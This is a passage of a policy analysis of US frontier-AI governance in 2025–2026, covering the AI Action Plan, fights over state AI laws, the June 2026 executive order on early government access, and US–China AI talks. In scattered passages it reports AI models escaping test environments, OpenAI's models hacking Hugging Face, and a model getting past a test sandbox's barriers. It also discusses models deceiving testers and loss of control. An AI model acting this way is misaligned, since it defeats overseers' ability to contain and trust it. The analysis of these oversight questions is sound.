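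| Loosening rules on construction | 5 | Four actions on environmental permits for data centres and their power supply; one on conditions attached to chip subsidies |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | 3 | A research programme led by DARPA, the defence research agency; priority in the national research plan; a hackathon to test AI systems |
| Evaluation in general | 5 | Guidelines for agencies; research on measurement; meetings twice a year; sites for trying out AI systems; a consortium on standards |
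| National-security tests of frontier models | 4 | Tests with American developers; tests of foreign models; hiring researchers; keeping the tests up to date |
| Biosecurity | 3 | Mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA by federally funded institutions; data sharing between suppliers; a word-for-word repeat of the action on keeping tests up to date |
| Cybersecurity, secure design and incident response | 8 | Sharing information about threats and flaws; standards for defence and intelligence agencies; adding AI to emergency procedures |

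There are 15 safety actions if we count only those on interpretability, evaluation, frontier testing and biosecurity, or 14 if we count the repeated one once. That is more than the five on AI rules and the five on construction combined. CAISI has a part in 16 different actions, though "safety" had just been removed from its name.

But the two kinds of action differ greatly in force, because a single action on AI rules can undo many safeguards. Under one of the five, the White House budget office is to work with every federal agency to find and repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hinders AI, including guidance and agreements between agencies. Another reopens trade commission investigations begun under Biden, along with final orders that already bind companies.

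Most of the plan's safety actions are to support research, convene meetings or advise agencies. CAISI is to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, so a company can presumably decline. No recommended action covers what officials should do if a test shows a model is too dangerous to release. The plan sets no budget for any of these actions. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals.

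The strictest safety measure, in the part on biosecurity, would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wants this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The measure would help against one of the most feared forms of misuse, but it applies to research laboratories rather than AI developers. The main condition on frontier developers is that, to win federal contracts, they must ensure their models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

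The plan does warn that the most powerful AI systems may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and that AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens. It is much weaker on loss of control. It says that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it calls for research on "AI control systems", but it justifies this research by saying that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. The plan has no equivalent of Biden's third example, a model that deceives people to escape their control.

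### Arguments for and against the plan

Supporters of the plan have two main arguments. The first is that an American lead is itself a safety measure. This is also Anthropic's case for chip controls, and the later discussion of the race model covers when it holds. The second, narrower argument comes from the White House. American models are the most advanced, so their dangers are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have, and testing them gives early warning. This is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for repealing a duty to report test results, since a government that receives fewer reports gets less warning.

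The second argument is that early rules cost a lot and are often wrong. The free-market think tank R Street makes this argument in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praises Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new things without asking first. Vance added that heavy rules protect established companies, which can afford lawyers. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations gives the argument against early rules some support, because computing power is a rough measure of danger and a smaller, cleverly trained model could be dangerous but fall below the threshold. Biden's order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly, so an outdated number can be a reason to revise the rule rather than abolish it.

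Business leaders also praised the plan. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called it "quite strong" and liked its clear mission and removal of roadblocks, according to a White House collection of endorsements kept by the American Presidency Project. Levie's company benefits when customers adopt AI quickly, so his approval is weak evidence about the plan's safety.

The first objection to the plan is that it frames AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues' warning about a race to the bottom applies directly to this framing, as do Jeffrey Ding's doubts about the value of a larger lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also argues that governments that give up regulation for security end up with neither a lasting lead nor safety. These criticisms apply even if the plan includes safety work, because they concern what happens when that work would delay an American model. The plan does not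 instruct officials to put safety first in such a case.

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk still liked much of the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously, objected to the rhetoric of dominance but titled his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". Anthropic welcomed the support for testing and interpretability, but asked for stricter chip controls and for legal standards on what developers disclose about safety. Both had expected worse from an administration whose vice president had mocked safety in Paris, which may have made them generous. But their praise for the individual recommendations was reasonable, because an agency that carried out all 14 would know far more about frontier models than before.

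The plan therefore aims mainly to win the race, but it includes a safety research programme. The programme may prove valuable if officials fund it, because good rules require good tests. But it would be useful in an emergency only if the government had powers that the White House did not ask for.

### The attempt to block state AI laws

With few federal rules left to remove, state laws became the main target of deregulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Lawyers call it pre-emption when federal law overrides state law. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

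That vote is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than its margin suggests. Senators had many other reasons to protect state laws, including children's safety, artists' rights and a general dislike of orders from Washington.

Three weeks later, the White House took a milder line in the Action Plan. It said that federal money for AI should not go to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but that the federal government should also not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". Nobody defined either term, so state legislators had to guess which laws might cost their states federal money.

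In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In early December, Republican leaders in Congress failed to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an order on 11 December that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, so overriding these laws durably still required an act of Congress.

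In June 2026, lawmakers made another attempt to limit state AI laws, on different terms. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would also face audits every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

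Within a year, the proposed ban had shrunk from ten years to three, and its supporters were offering federal safety duties in exchange. In a statement carried by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), Obernolte presented the draft as a way to promote innovation and keep America in the lead while protecting people from emerging risks.

The offer satisfied few of those worried about AI. House Democrats opposed it within hours, Tech Times reported, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Under the draft's wording on development, states could probably still have regulated how employers or landlords use AI, but a law like SB 53, which applies to the companies that build frontier models, would have been an obvious target. The ban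 would have most restricted the state laws most relevant to catastrophe, so its effect on safety would have depended on whether the federal audits were any better than those laws.

Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The power to block models would go well beyond anything in Biden's order.

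On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy proposed a third approach in an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In the press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the federal requirements "a floor – not a ceiling". States could add stronger protections, and Maloy stressed that Utah would keep room for its own safeguards. The sponsors had not yet introduced the bill and were still asking experts to comment on the text. Almost a year and a half after the Senate's vote, Congress had neither blocked state AI laws nor set a federal minimum.

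### Congress and catastrophic risk

Congress now gives far more attention to AI catastrophe than it did when the White House wrote the Action Plan. Bills to address the risk were rare then, and many members had said almost nothing of substance about AI. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced one of the few, which would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them to a federal testing programme.

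By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Restrepo thought one of them, the FRONTIER Act, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI (2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

Incidents seem to have contributed more to this than warnings about the future. Jacobs complained that the industry polices itself even though its models have escaped from tests and hacked into other firms. Her example is close to loss of control, the danger on which the Action Plan is weakest. Beyer cited both recent incidents and experts' warnings but did not name a particular danger.

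The most important difference between their outline and White House policy is that the outline's rules would be mandatory. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Maloy wants outsiders to check the companies' work before their systems go into wide use. The White House had moved some way towards oversight by then, but its June 2026 order only asks companies to provide early access voluntarily and, as Defense One (2026) reported, forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance.

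The disagreement crosses party lines. A Utah Republican helped write the strictest House outline, and a Massachusetts Democrat helped write the draft that would freeze state laws. Some supporters of binding rules also want the United States to win the race. Obernolte hopes a single national standard will help American companies stay ahead, and he is willing to accept audits to get it.

Congress has proposed far more AI rules than it has passed. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. At the end of September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) predicted that only one AI measure would have any chance before the November elections. That measure, which the article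 called relatively toothless, concerned AI's effect on electricity bills.

Part of the delay comes from a disagreement among members who want federal safety rules over whether to accept pre-emption of state laws in exchange. Each side can block the other. Some of it is ordinary congressional slowness in an election year. Sponsoring a bill carries little political risk, so a floor vote would show much more clearly who is prepared to slow an American company down. There is little time left to hold one, because bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

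## The American order on early access to frontier models, June 2026

While Congress was still debating AI bills, the Trump administration had to decide whether the government should examine the most capable models before anyone outside the companies could use them. On 21 May 2026 President Trump refused to sign an order on this, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a slightly weaker version. This is the clearest case on record of a government weighing safety against speed, because both texts are public and Trump told reporters his reason.

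### Mythos and the alarm of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release. Mythos was a general-purpose model whose unusually strong coding and reasoning skills also made it very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon and Apple, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. By October it was moving these partners into a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

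The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and any similar models that followed. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting and its purpose on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

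On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on barring its models from autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

### Voluntary testing agreements

The first policy response extended an existing arrangement. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already had agreements from 2024 to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. On 5 May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often provide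 versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

This was a real change from putting rapid innovation first in order to beat China, but a less sharp one than Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described. The Action Plan had recommended such tests the year before, and CAISI had never stopped testing. The agreements also have limits. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 versions did not provide for public transparency about the results.

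CAISI was not in a strong position either. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials reportedly pushed out after four days. Later in May, the announcement of the new agreements disappeared from a government website. Officials did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

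### The signing called off on 21 May

The White House also wanted a process involving the security agencies. It sent a draft order to industry representatives late on 19 May, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI supported it. The next day Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the draft would postpone the decision on what to do if government tests showed a model was dangerous.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reconstructs how the order was postponed. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump said he had postponed the order because he disliked parts of it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and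 that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

David Sacks, who had already left his post as Trump's AI adviser, had called the president to argue against signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein date the call to that morning, but Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, reports that Sacks raised the matter the evening before. Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary scheme would eventually become compulsory.

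Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign, as did some of the president's allies outside government. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to Trump to ask for mandatory tests of advanced models, a request that went well beyond the draft. Trump's own supporters were therefore divided, and the industry was split as well.

Other accounts of the cancellation are less flattering. Politico reported that the most senior executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. One unnamed source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers" wanted. Either could have contributed, but the reason Trump gave matches what Sacks had just told him, and the main change to the final text directly addresses that complaint.

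### The draft and the signed order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, without the ceremony he had planned in May, according to Fortune (2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the text nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May.

| Subject | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer releases the model to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
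| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| What the government measures | Advanced cyber capabilities | The same |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | The same |
| Action if a model proves dangerous | None specified | None specified |

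Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Press reports in May had described a review of at least 90 days, but both versions of the order set a maximum and no minimum. A developer could technically have taken part under either version by giving the government access to a model for a few hours.

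The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with its trusted partners, which is usually before the public release, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes. The cut therefore shortened the time that officials have a model largely to themselves. It did not limit how long banks or power companies may then use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses, and most of the protection would probably come from those repairs.

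Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that the 90 days was a real drawback, because companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not. They also questioned whether CAISI had the resources to review every model that might be waiting in a 90-day window, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had noted that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. That pace is a good reason to hire more testers but a poor reason to shorten the review, because the same staff would still receive six models every three months and would have less time for tests that cannot be hurried.

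### How a model moves through the process

The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
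2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model before the public and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part at any step. If it takes part and the tests go badly, it can still release the model, because the order gives the government no power to stop the release.

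Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Officials therefore cannot use this section as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Many summaries miss this distinction, which mattered within two weeks, and treat the clause as a ban on licensing.

Most of the rest of the order concerns the government's own computers. Agencies had 30 days to improve their defences and to form a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, where companies and officials could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. A week after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

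### Cyberattack and loss of control

The NSA's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could deceive its testers or give excellent advice on making a pathogen would fall outside the order if it were mediocre at hacking. Biden's 2023 order covered biological weapons and evasion of human control as well as cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service describes the difference as an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

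The two subjects overlap because an AI system would need some of the same hacking skills to break out of a test environment or copy itself to another computer. The NSA's tests could therefore identify models that are capable of escaping, but the order does not ask the NSA to assess whether a model would try. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly, but they too let the developer decide whether to release a model.

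### The national security memorandum of 5 June

Three days after signing the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting careful governance first to putting fast adoption first. Under the new memorandum, agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

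The memorandum comes closer than the order to describing loss of control. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and tells agencies to prioritize research on this. Agencies also had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Carrying out these requirements well would better prepare the government for a system that misbehaves, even if its main concern were military reliability.

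But the memorandum also treats AI companies as a threat to the government's control of military AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The quarrel with Anthropic probably explains much of this. A military has good reason to want tools that a supplier cannot switch off in wartime. But the rule could also delay a developer that discovered a model was dangerous and needed to withdraw it quickly, since the developer would first have to persuade the agency relying on it.

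The memorandum also asks agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology from theft, through joint security research, staff vetting and mock attacks. Preventing theft serves both the race with China and safety, because a developer cannot control a stolen model.

### From a voluntary process to export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the department had relied on national security export controls, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the instruction unprecedented. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to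 be sure of complying.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). He wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick seems to have meant something closer to national loyalty than the word's usual sense in AI research, which is that a system pursues the aims its makers intended.

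The government also influenced OpenAI's next release. On 26 June OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked it to abandon a planned open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that after the action against Anthropic no developer could treat such a request as optional.

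That conclusion is persuasive as a description of OpenAI's position in June, although outsiders can't know whether the company would have agreed anyway. Brennan Center (2026) also saw the "chaotic" ban on Fable as a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Sacks had warned that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, but the compulsion came from export law, which the government could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that the White House would improvise under pressure if it had no settled process, and it improvised even after it had a process on paper.

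The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the beginning of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to an official's account in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that companies not invited to the 4 August meeting did not know its contents. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that it was the big companies that had read the rules, and that officials had largely left out open-source developers.

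The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article. Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, but it is much harder to see why the public should not know how long reviews last or who counts as a trusted partner. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*.

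The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary arrangement with American companies was unlikely to reach Chinese developers. It could have included American developers of open models, but the Action Plan had encouraged open releases.

### Race pressure or a vivid danger

Trump's words support the view that racing to win weakened a safety measure. He gave the lead over China as his reason for not signing, and the one substantial change in the final text cut the government's time with a model by two thirds. The change traded safety for speed, though the trade was modest because the longer review would also have been voluntary. It was not quite corner-cutting, because the United States had no 90-day review to abandon.

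The other explanation starts from how unlikely such an order had seemed. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's reporting duty on its first day and sent its vice president to Paris to dismiss talk of safety. After Mythos, its Treasury secretary warned banks within hours and argued for a review of new models within weeks. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at BGR, said Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

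The danger explains more of the government's behavior than the race does. Without Mythos there would probably have been no order for Sacks to weaken, and his argument about China delayed it by twelve days and changed one important number. The order required almost no sacrifice from the government, so what officials did later in June is stronger evidence of how seriously they took the danger. The controls on Anthropic are hard to interpret, because a government that only wanted to keep American technology from foreigners, or to punish a company it was already fighting, might have done the same. The request to OpenAI is clearer evidence, because officials had no comparable feud with that company and they held back the broad release of a leading American model for about twelve days during what they call a race.

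The warning from Mythos had advantages that warnings about other AI risks lack. The company that built the model said it was dangerous, the flaws were in software that everyone uses, and Bessent was already responsible for the banks that attackers might target. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, suggest that the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. On the order's present terms, that oversight seems unlikely to extend to loss of control. If CAISI found that a new model deceived its testers but was no better at hacking than rival models, the NSA's threshold would not cover it, and officials would have to ask an American company to wait without being able to point to any vulnerable banks.

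## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Around the last two meetings, both men talked about AI within hours of each other, which makes their views easier to compare. Trump opposed controls on the technology, while Xi wanted it kept under human control. Their officials agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

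### Beijing in May

The Beijing summit lasted two days and ended on 15 May, according to the news site Commersant. In *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Stan (2026) reported that the two leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and North Korea, but does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi had talked about guardrails, but six days after the summit ended, Trump refused to sign the order on early access to frontier models because it might get in the way of America's lead over China.

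### The United Nations in September

By September, Trump was calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he disliked the usual name. He used the term for any kind of AI, so an American statement that he and Xi discussed SI doesn't necessarily mean they discussed machines far more capable than people.

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The next day, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, addressed the Security Council.

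Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later build a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

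Others in the room worried more about who would control AI. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said the greater risk was that a few companies and countries would control it. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer, and when his staff tried to use closed American models to help defend it, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China instead. Pakistan's foreign minister, whose country helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones.

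The session was unusual for Trump because two leading American developers were asking the world's governments for more rules, while American presidents usually hear from companies that want fewer. The proposals would also benefit the two developers commercially, since large companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly disagreed with them that week, so Trump could still find industry support for doing nothing.

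### Washington on 24 September

On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that "our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken the law, so this guardrail would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

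Hours later, standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good, and to ensure that its development was "always under human control". In the same sentence, he said that AI should serve people's well-being (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). According to the Chinese readout of the talks, the two sides could also continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

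The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) called these remarks the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, but neither man described such a threat. Xi's words were general enough to cover both misuse and loss of control, and he had said much the same in Shanghai in July.

Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it was did not match what Xi said that day, but it was closer to Chinese policy than the contrast in tone suggests. Xi asked for more management of AI but did not ask for development to slow, and that month China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown.

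Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, saying that a slowdown would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Earlier in September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He kept to this race framing during Xi's friendly state visit.

### The American and Chinese accounts

The White House announced the results on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed them the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word. They set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and commit the two countries to establishing a channel for incidents. Their differences mostly concern names and the role of international institutions.

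| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| International rules | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | The UN should be the main channel, with the dialogue alongside it |

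Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported diplomacy on AI but rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether a dialogue with Washington alone meant that China was moving towards the American model. Guo answered that China still wanted the UN to have the leading role in global AI governance (Global Times, 2026, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*).

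The seemingly trivial dispute over the name casts some doubt on how carefully the White House described the results, since it announced that Xi had agreed to a term that his government did not use the next day. Chinese officials do adopt some American wording. In May the White House said the new relationship rested on "fairness and reciprocity", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not find in the Chinese readouts. By late September Guo was using the phrase, with "respect" added in front. Chinese officials did not adopt "super intelligence" in the same way, perhaps because it would make China's earlier documents on AI governance look out of date, or simply because it is Trump's word.

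Another difference is that Washington sees the dialogue as a limited arrangement between the two leading powers, while Beijing sees it as one route towards global governance of AI, which Kratsios wants to prevent. The two governments can exchange views for some time without resolving this, but it would matter as soon as one of them proposed a common rule.

### The incident alert channel

On 20 September, four days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Afterwards, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent compared AI to other cross-border activity and said more transparency between the top two AI powers was very important. ABC News also reported that China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two men had discussed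 issues "relating to AI".

Bessent gave a fuller explanation on 10 November, in a speech reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He did not give an example, but one possibility is that an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test and breaks into an American power company. Officials in Washington might not be able to tell the accident from an attack by the Chinese state, and a prompt message from Beijing could stop them from retaliating.

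Both governments have agreed to create such a channel but have left most of its design open. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

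The channel's scope would determine whether Washington had to tell Beijing about an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke into the company's systems. If the channel covers only threats to national security, Washington could have treated the attack as a private matter and told Beijing nothing. If it covers every model that escapes from a test, Washington would have had to tell its main rival that OpenAI had lost control of some of its models. The same question would arise in China over Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that got past the barriers of a British test environment in August. The British found that problem, so Beijing might have had nothing to report until London told it.

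A government also has to learn of an incident before it can pass on a warning. No U.S. federal law yet requires developers to report incidents, so American warnings would depend partly on what companies chose to disclose. A government that knows about an incident still has a reason to stay silent, because an alert reveals a weakness and perhaps an unexpected capability. The channel could still be useful despite these problems. In the example of the power company, the Chinese government would badly want to be believed, and it would help to have a trusted official to call.

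### The dialogue and its November round

China's commerce ministry counts the New York talks as the first AI dialogue. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a ministry spokesman says it took place during the eighth round of talks under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The same officials were dealing with AI safety, tariffs and investment. This arrangement puts AI safety in front of people whom both presidents trust and gives it a regular place on the calendar. It also makes it easy for either side to trade safety for something else, especially since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

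Bessent expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This plan comes closer to frontier safety than anything else in the agreements, but it would be awkward for both governments. American officials would have to decide whether to show Chinese officials testing methods that they keep secret from the American public, and China's mandatory tests deal mainly with political content.

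It is unclear whether the November round took place. The talks were still due on 17 November, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting two days later would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the Chinese account of that meeting, mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor progress on the alert channel. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, but either way no result is known.

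### Shenzhen on 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Earlier that day, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which they had to manage very carefully. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then said that the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of robust regulation" that would control and stifle SI.

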